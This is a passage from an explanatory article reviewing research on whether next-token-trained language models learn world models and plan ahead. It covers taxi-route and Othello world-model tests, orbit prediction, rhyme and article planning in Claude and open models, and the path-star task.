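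The program does so well because many different boards allow the same next moves. Two boards might differ in every column and still have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns. Next-token training is stricter than this test, since a network that loses count will eventually make errors that raise its loss. But if those errors are rare, a network can merge states that allow the same next tokens and still predict extremely well.

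### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested for this with taxi rides. They represented each ride as a sequence of tokens that gave the starting point, the destination and then every turn as a compass direction. They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

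The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal. The network trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time, for pairs of starting point and destination that were not in its training data.

The researchers then ran two further tests. One, the compression test, compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if any turn did not meet that threshold.

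The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different situations, using continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences produced by the network that are real.

Finally, they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

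| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision, recall | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% | With 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied, using real streets wherever they could and adding a false one only when a route made no sense without it. Even the map from the network trained on random walks included streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would need flyovers. Occasional random mistakes don't seem to explain this, because adding errors to genuine routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

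The random-walk network's compression score is harder to interpret than the other results because it depends on the 1% cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01%, the network passed 79% of the time and still distinguished different situations almost perfectly, so in some of the failures at 1% it had treated a legal turn as unlikely rather than impossible. The score was 100% when the test looked only one turn ahead, which shows that a next-token test can miss many failures.

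Chatbots of the time failed a similar test on logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about where three people were sitting when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it judged every further statement the same way under both sets in only 21% of cases.

### A good map and a lost taxi

A network could produce impossible routes because its map is wrong, or because its map is good but it loses track of where the taxi is. Routes alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they identified the taxi's current position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Probes also predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy on intersections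 outside their training data.

The network uses this information. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection, one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When they removed that representation, its turns stayed legal but it had great difficulty reaching distant places.

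The network makes errors mainly when it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a relatively small part of its activations, so the representations overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can become more active and lead to an illegal turn. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to produce the strange map.

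This also changes what the compression result means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, and in all of them the activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When they continuously strengthened the signal for the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a particularly hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Because this fixed only some of the failures, failing to track its position may not be the network's only problem.

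They also found merging, but it was partly useful. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar activations, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. In a smaller network they followed through training, these groups formed early and individual intersections became distinct later, so a network that merges states may be partway through learning to tell them apart.

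The networks trained on shortest routes, by contrast, lacked the map. Only 13% of intersections met the 90% standard in the network trained without traffic, and 17% in the network trained with traffic.

### Learning from a few examples

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed a different kind of test, which looks at how a trained network learns something new. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when it has few examples. If a network organises Othello games by the position on the board, then what it learns about one game should carry over to another that reached the same board by a different order of moves. Their inductive bias probe measures this in five steps:

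1. Choose the states to test for, such as positions in Othello.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves to match. Sequences that lead to the same state always get the same label.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these examples.
4. Use the copy to label other sequences.
5. Repeat this for 100 sets of random labels, and compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of sequences.

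Two sequences should always get matching labels if they lead to the same state, and labels should match only about as often as they would by chance if the states differ. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 means the model does no better than an uninformative one.

In one test, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every network's top predictions were legal, but the transformer scored 0.48 for recognizing when two states were the same and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The scores were higher on shorter lines. On Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures.

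Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling different boards apart was lower when the boards allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). When they trained a network to write out the whole board, its incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves.

This is good evidence of merging, but the Othello scores are weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent the board. A transformer with no pretraining scored similarly on same states (0.71) and much higher on different ones (0.84). The test also uses random labels, so a network that represents every square correctly may score lower because it treats boards that differ by one disc as similar and gives them the same label. On a more natural question, whether black or white has more discs, pretraining raised the transformer's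 accuracy from 75% to 96%, so it had evidently learned a lot about the board that it could reuse.

### Many local rules

Interventions on Othello-GPT had already shown that it uses a representation of the board to choose legal moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the network also works out which discs have changed colour, rather than recording only where players placed them. The paper's baseline is the accuracy possible with a board on which no disc ever flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

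*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Karvonen and three co-authors, suggests that a network trained to predict Othello moves tracks the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Under one rule, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The report also found neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs that make one move legal. In three of the eight layers, such neurons accurately recognised 75% of the 1,036 patterns that matter. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single neat algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

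Many rough rules working in parallel may be close to the best the network can do with its architecture. The obvious method is to update the board after each move, but that can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't feed a finished board from an earlier move back into its lower layers, as a reader points out in a comment on the report. Together the rules still produce a board that the network uses, so they amount to a world model, though it might fail in rare positions that the rules don't cover.

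### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their future positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' coordinates. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained the model further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

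After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when they used it on a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

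The five strange formulas show that the predicted forces were wrong, but not that the network contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the numbers contain large errors.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than the tokens for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its token had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. This matters because a network can't apply a law that depends on distances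 if it can't measure them accurately.

In simplified experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this learned map was roughly proportional to:

(number of intervals)^1.33 ÷ (amount of training data)^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained it to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual next positions. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this, because the transformer learned to handle imperfect input. With the best amount of noise, the transformer predicted orbits more accurately than the token-based networks at every amount of data they tried.

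It still didn't find Newton's law. What it represented depended on how many positions it could look back on:

| Positions available | Probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Probes for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given 100 of a planet's positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to do this well, but the network can use them to estimate the planet's velocity, then use the force on the planet to work out the next position.

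The network with the longer context predicted orbits better, which explains why training would favour Kepler's solution. Ellipses also describe these orbits correctly. The network got the world wrong only in that its description would not transfer to new problems as Newton's would.

Liu and colleagues' success with forces supports only a narrow conclusion. They probed the network without intervening on it, so they showed that it represents the force but not that it uses this representation. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so they didn't test whether the network had learned how gravity depends on mass. They also chose a context of two positions because they already knew what form Newton's laws take.

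### How much of this comes from the objective?

The objective alone can't explain why some networks failed, because others with the same objective succeeded. On the taxi study's tests, an Othello network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and when 1% of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, it made illegal moves in a third of its games. Keyon Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random games include bad moves that champions wouldn't make.

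The championship collection was also much smaller, but the taxi results suggest that quantity isn't enough. The routes with traffic contained 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, but the network trained on them did hardly any better. A taxi that always takes a short route rarely ends up off course, so its routes contain little information about how to recover. Beckmann and colleagues also concluded that data mattered more than the other factors they compared.

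The training objective is also part of the cause. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token loss doesn't push it to keep a compact summary of the current state. They added a second loss that measures how well a small helper network can predict the transformer's next activations from its current activations and the next token.

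A follow-up study trained models on the random-walk routes for six passes instead of the original study's one. With next-token loss alone, the compression score was 0.65 and 85% of routes were valid with 75% detours, already an improvement on the original results. Adding a second loss raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% with detours, but didn't improve compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it did improve compression on the shortest routes.

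Next-token training favors whatever computation best predicts the training data, whether or not it would work elsewhere. If a distinction rarely affects the next token, or a shortcut predicts just as well, training does little to make the network learn more. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of a world model that works in unfamiliar situations. However, one network did learn a usable map of Manhattan from lists of turns, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' stronger claim that a next-token predictor cannot have a world model.

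## Do language models plan ahead as they write?

A model could track perfectly what a text describes and still choose each word without considering how the sentence will end. But accurate next-token prediction sometimes means looking ahead, because the right probability for "an" depends on which nouns are likely to follow. Critics argue that a model can't look ahead because the later text doesn't exist yet, but a network might represent "accountant" in its activations before it writes the article. It might instead favour "a", which is right most of the time. Both methods can produce the same text, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

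### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning "latent" if it happens in the model's activations and the model never writes it out. They set two conditions for it. First, the model must have a representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word or idea (forward planning). Second, the same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one (backward planning).

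A model plans forward if representing a word in advance leads it to write that word later. It plans backward if the representation also shapes the words before that one. A model can plan forward without planning backward. For example, when it reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" did not affect the choice of "is".

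Decoding a later word from the activations doesn't establish either condition. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict numbers far down the list, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. Hanna and Ameisen found a less obvious example when they repeated an experiment that an earlier study had treated as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe of Llama-3 8B's activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear.

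They then replaced those activations, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. The models still had access to the rest of the original prompt, so the choice may depend on activations that were not replaced. The wording before the animal's name also showed little sign of preparation. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives could describe most animals.

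### How Claude writes a couplet

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a final word that rhymed and made sense.

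The researchers found that the model had candidates for the line's last word before it began writing the line. The sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words with that rhyme, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features later made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. They also activated features that are usually active before comparisons, which raised the probability of "like" in the middle of the line.

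When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The line no longer compared his hunger to a rabbit, so the planned word had influenced the construction of the line as well as its ending. Changing the features affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without an insertion, Haiku ended the second line with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it described the path of "a lone white rabbit". Other lines were clumsier, such as one describing a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful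 and green".

The inserted words mostly didn't rhyme with the first lines, so the 70% figure measures how well the model can write towards a word inserted into its activations, not how often it picks a word in advance by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, Haiku may have improvised, or the tracing method may have missed the features. They say this method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples to prove that certain mechanisms exist, not to estimate how common they are.

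Still, the carrot couplet meets both conditions, so it is a counterexample to the claim that a system writing one token at a time cannot plan.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The simplest backward planning involves a single word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights 458 descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is". On descriptions that needed "a" next, all the models were right more than 80% of the time. On those that needed "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle sizes did gradually better, and only the 14-billion-weight model was right more than 80% of the time.

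In that model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the strength of such features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the description called for "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to use the planned noun mainly to switch to "an".

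One objection is that the representation of "accountant" might simply be similar to that of "an" and so promote it directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct influence. The effects were much weaker. Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is a less plausible explanation for their second task, in which the number of dogs fell from five to one and the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before writing the number. The larger models succeeded at this too.

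The small models often failed the dog task by writing "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number once they reached it, but had not used it to choose the verb. The 4- and 8-billion-weight models were in between. They had features for the planned noun in the "a/an" task, but far fewer of these were active when they chose the wrong article.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found the same kind of planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they took questions answered by one noun or the other and averaged a model's activations at the question mark separately for each answer. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new question, a technique called steering. In all 23 models, this changed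 the answer and also shifted the article before it towards the one that suited the new noun.

The two results are compatible. Maar and colleagues pushed the models strongly towards a noun and showed that the noun can influence the article. In the other study's basic test, the noun had to influence the article without that push, and reliably enough to overcome the model's tendency to write "a". A connection between the noun and the article seems to form in small models, but it becomes dependable only in larger ones.

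### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Studies of couplets disagree more. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that represented a later word and whose suppression would change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text. None met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it, so Gemma had apparently improvised a good rhyme.

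Maar and colleagues, however, concluded that all 23 of their models plan rhymes. They collected first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king", and steered the models from one family to another at the end of the first line. Given a first line that ended in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

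To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had ended in "trick". If the words of the second line lead up to the rhyme, the model should tend to pick a word from the right rhyme family even without the first line. All the models did this more often than chance, and they did about as well on lines steered toward a new rhyme as on ordinary lines.

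Hanna and Ameisen tried something similar with Qwen3 and mostly failed to find backward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another. This steering made the model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering. With the steering still on, the model was equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme, so steering had changed the words in the second line without making them suit the new rhyme any better.

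Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest model of each family they did much better there than after the second line had begun. Ma and Rui then ran the model on two versions of a first line, ending in "doom" and "dread" for example. They copied activations from the second version into the first and checked whether the model now rhymed with "dread". For the largest model in each family, copying the activations from every layer gave these results:

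| Model | New rhyme after copying activations at the first line's last word | After copying them at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Copying just one layer at the line break redirected 63% of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes. No other model relied much on the information there, although probes found it in several. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. The evidence comes from only five pairs of lines, and the redirection rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

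### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about where in the text to change the model's activations. Changing them at the first line's last word is almost like changing the word itself. Suppose the first line ends in "doom", and the model writes most of the second line without using any rhyme information, then uses the activations at "doom" to choose a rhyme. If those activations have been changed to resemble the ones for "dread", the model will rhyme with "dread" even though it had no plan. A line break has no sound, so the model must have carried forward any rhyme information found there. That makes the line break a better place to look for a plan.

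Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their measurements therefore agree with Ma and Rui's on the models both teams tested, but the two teams differ in what they count as planning.

A model might also choose its rhyme after the line break, perhaps halfway through the second line. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen traced a mechanism in which features that recognise the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to the end of the first, which brings over the rhyme sound. Similarly, two attention heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of words only towards the end. A model that works this way has a few words in which to prepare for the rhyme, whereas Haiku had the whole line.

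The tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place. The line and the steering both pushed the model strongly towards a particular rhyme, so a small effect from the earlier words of the second line might not have been visible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes even a slight effect detectable but can also pick up things other than planning. For example, a first line that ends in "pain" invites a gloomy second line, which may be more likely to end in "vain" or "rain" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering makes this less likely because the first line stays the same, but the change in activations could affect the mood of the second line as well as its rhyme.

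Ma and Rui's intervention showed only that Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it later. It didn't test backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to suit the rhyme. Their prompts included the first few words of the second line, and they measured only whether the rhyme changed.

Finally, a model can plan for a sound without planning for a word. Haiku had specific candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", which imply different sentences. Most of the features in Qwen3's couplets represented only a sound, which gives much less guidance about the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for specific words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in the middle of simple stories, the 14-billion-weight model sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring dream" for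 "dream". But only about 10% of its attempts included the word, stayed coherent and prepared for the word properly.

The experiments show that many open models carry a rhyme forward and that some adjust the last few words to fit it. Clear cases of a model shaping a whole line around a chosen word come mainly from Haiku.

### Preparing for later words or reusing earlier work

Wu and colleagues ask instead whether a network does extra work now to help it predict later tokens, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call the breadcrumbs explanation, is that the information most useful for predicting the next token also happens to help with later ones, without the network doing any extra work for them.

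"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests "myopic" training, which removes any reward for pre-caching, or computing information only because it will help predict later words. This training did little harm to a small model of English, so most of the look-ahead in models of that size seems to come from breadcrumbs, which are information the model computes to predict the next word that also helps it predict later ones.

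Some skills do depend on pre-caching. In a toy task from *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, a network reads random letters and then has to write the letter that most often came after "A". The simplest solution is to mark each letter that follows an "A" as it comes in. The marks don't help predict the next letter, because it is random. Two-layer networks with myopic training never learned the task.

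A model can plan without pre-caching. When a later word affects the choice of the next one, a model can learn to plan even if training only rewards it for predicting the next token, which the critics overlook. For example, a representation of "accountant" helps a model predict the very next token, "an", so even myopic training would reward it. Holding a rhyme from the line break until the end of the line is different, because for most of that time it may not help predict the next word.

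### How far ahead do models look?

In ordinary text, language models seem to plan a few tokens ahead. Besides studying couplets, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in passages from a general collection of text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets, probes predicted rhyme words much more accurately, even though these were also about eight tokens past the line break on average.

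This doesn't rule out longer plans in prose. The probes looked for one exact token and were trained on only 1,000 passages. A plan to end a paragraph with a complaint about the weather might not include any particular word.

How far ahead a network looks also depends on the task it is trained on. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. They compressed each network's activations into short codes, then measured how much the code for the prompt revealed about the activations that determined each later token. On one task, which used sentences from an invented grammar, the prompt's code revealed the most about the first token the network wrote, and only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later.

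The other task was to find a route through a network of points, given a list of connections in random order. The prompt's activations revealed more about the second point along a short route than about the first. This is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal, as a person might. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a dead end. Even when the model gave one correct route, its earlier activations were more closely related to the other correct route than to the dead end, by a factor of 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for longer ones. The model may therefore compute alternative routes before settling on one.

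Training the networks to predict several tokens at once did not consistently change these measures of planning. The results are correlations, and the team did not change the activations to see whether the route changed. The list of connections also determines which routes are correct, so some of the correlation could exist before the network has worked out an answer.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that how far ahead a model plans can change as it writes. They asked a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, to keep guessing the heights of random British adults. The models' activations predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it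 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues think that a human prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model, and that its plans become more stable as its own writing fills the context.

A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always chose the most likely token, which often leads to loops, and loops are as predictable as the sequence 0, 2, 4. Each estimate of this improvement also used only 69 lists but thousands of activations, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. The experiment included no interventions, so it can't show whether the models' plans became firmer or the text just became more predictable.

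Models may write towards a goal over much longer distances when the prompt supplies the goal. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that if someone hints at a wrong answer, a model will often write a chain of thought that justifies that answer, which comes much later in the text. This resembles backward planning, although the model didn't have to come up with the answer itself.

### Did next-token training produce the planning?

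Haiku and many of the open models in these studies have had post-training. If planning appeared only after that stage, it would be little evidence of what models can learn from next-token prediction.

Base models plan too. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen3 did slightly better than the post-trained ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but when the choice was between "is" and "are", only the post-trained versions learned to choose "is" reliably. This is probably because the a/an task resembles ordinary text, while the is/are task involves arithmetic, which developers emphasise in post-training. Maar and colleagues tested base versions of nearly all their models and found evidence of planning in those as well, though it was usually stronger after instruction tuning.

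Nainani and colleagues examined the difference between planning and improvising with 60 short programming exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they couldn't classify the other 36. One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The correct code has a comma after the name of the list and then an instruction containing the number 1, which tells Python to use the second item. Features for that "1" were already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list incorrectly.

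The base version solved all 11 exercises in which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned model had planned. The base version sometimes failed even when it had planned. In one exercise, it had features for two continuations of a formula, one correct and one with a mistaken minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. They concluded that instruction tuning had made the model better at choosing between plans it could already form. Their sample is small, though, and some of the features that passed their tests also promoted words unrelated to the program.

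Larger models generally did better on these tests. Apart from Haiku, the largest model tested had 70 billion weights. It showed no sign of relying on a rhyme stored at the line break, so size alone doesn't guarantee this kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce the loss, partly because training on correct text puts little pressure on them to plan. They suggest that reinforcement learning could add more pressure, since a model then has to continue from the words it has generated. Their experiments don't show what such training adds, because they used Qwen3 with its written reasoning switched off and did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

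## When does next-token training fail to teach planning?

Teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, can keep a model from learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this with a small planning task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, and their result is the critics' strongest technical argument. In his calculation about accumulating errors, LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and estimates how long it can go without a mistake, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training may never teach the model to predict a crucial token.

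### The path-star task

The task is to find a route through a network shaped like a star, in which several arms leave a start node. Here is an example with three arms:

- 12 → 31 → 7 → 45 → 90
- 12 → 88 → 20 → 3 → 61
- 12 → 56 → 64 → 19 → 27

The prompt lists the 12 connections in random order (3 → 61, 12 → 56, 7 → 45 and so on), followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 61. The model must write the path 12, 88, 20, 3, 61. The numbers change in each example, so the model can't memorise paths and has to learn how to find them.

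An easy method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 3 leads to 61, only 20 leads to 3, and only 88 leads to 20, so the first step must be 88. But teacher forcing supplies the correct path so far, which makes most of this work unnecessary:

| Node to predict | Path supplied | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 12 | Work back from 61 |
| 20 | 12, 88 | Find the connection that starts at 88 |
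| 3 | 12, 88, 20 | Find the connection that starts at 20 |
| 61 | 12, 88, 20, 3 | Find the connection that starts at 3, or copy the goal |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up in the last three rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned this look-up, its loss on those three nodes is almost zero, so it learns almost nothing more from them. Only the first step still has a substantial loss, which is log 3, or about 1.10, for a model that guesses evenly among the arms.

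In principle, that remaining loss could still teach the model to work backwards. But the model needs three look-ups in a row to find 88, and its guess doesn't improve until all three are right. Suppose the network could perform any of ten operations at each stage. Of the 1,000 combinations, one finds the answer and the other 999 are no better than guessing. Training makes small adjustments that each reduce the loss a little, and no such adjustment may exist here. With ten look-ups, there would be ten billion combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step from its own loss alone grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

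The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large), and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each learned up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, all three chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two arms and one time in five with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This is what we would expect if the models had learned only the look-up.

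A perfect next-token predictor exists for this task, but training doesn't find it. The loss gets stuck well above its lowest possible value, so Cao and Vempala's proof about coherent text doesn't apply here.

### Taking the shortcut away

Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained models to write the path in reverse, as 61, 3, 20, 88, 12. Every step, including the first, becomes a single look-up, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. These models still used teacher forcing and wrote one token at a time. The reversed path works like a chain of thought, because each node the model writes makes the next one easy to find.

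The other remedy, "teacherless" training, keeps the original order but replaces the correct path so far with copies of a meaningless token, so the model has to predict every node from the list of connections and the goal. On most graphs this was so hard that the models couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the whole task, including the first step. One of these models became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards from the goal without being shown how.

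Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the same thing happens with fiction. A novel may open with a conflict, then reveal a backstory, then use it to resolve the conflict. The novelist had to think of the backstory early, but a model can learn to predict the resolution from the two parts before it. They conjecture that such a model would therefore write arbitrary conflicts and force contrived endings onto them. They didn't test this, and ordinary prose offers many more clues to what is coming than a shuffled list of numbers.

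### How general is the failure?

Arvid Frydenlund, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has looked for the cause in two papers. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) confirmed the failure and then trained models to predict only the first step. These models failed just as badly, even though they had no shortcut to learn. This suggests that the first step is too hard to learn without the training signal from the other steps, and that the shortcut does harm by using up that signal rather than by interfering with the first step directly.

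Shuffling the connections also causes part of the difficulty. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and put the question before the graph, ordinary next-token training succeeded in all 11 runs, for every number of arms from two to five. This is only weak evidence that next-token training can teach planning, because the model can then find the first step by looking a fixed number of positions back from the goal. Frydenlund also proved that a standard transformer can represent a solution to the shuffled version, but this left open whether training could find it.

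Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that it can, after any of several small changes to the training data:

- hiding or replacing some nodes in the correct path, so that the model can't always look up the next one
- choosing any node on an arm as the goal, and not just the last
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on graphs with branching arms and testing on the original ones

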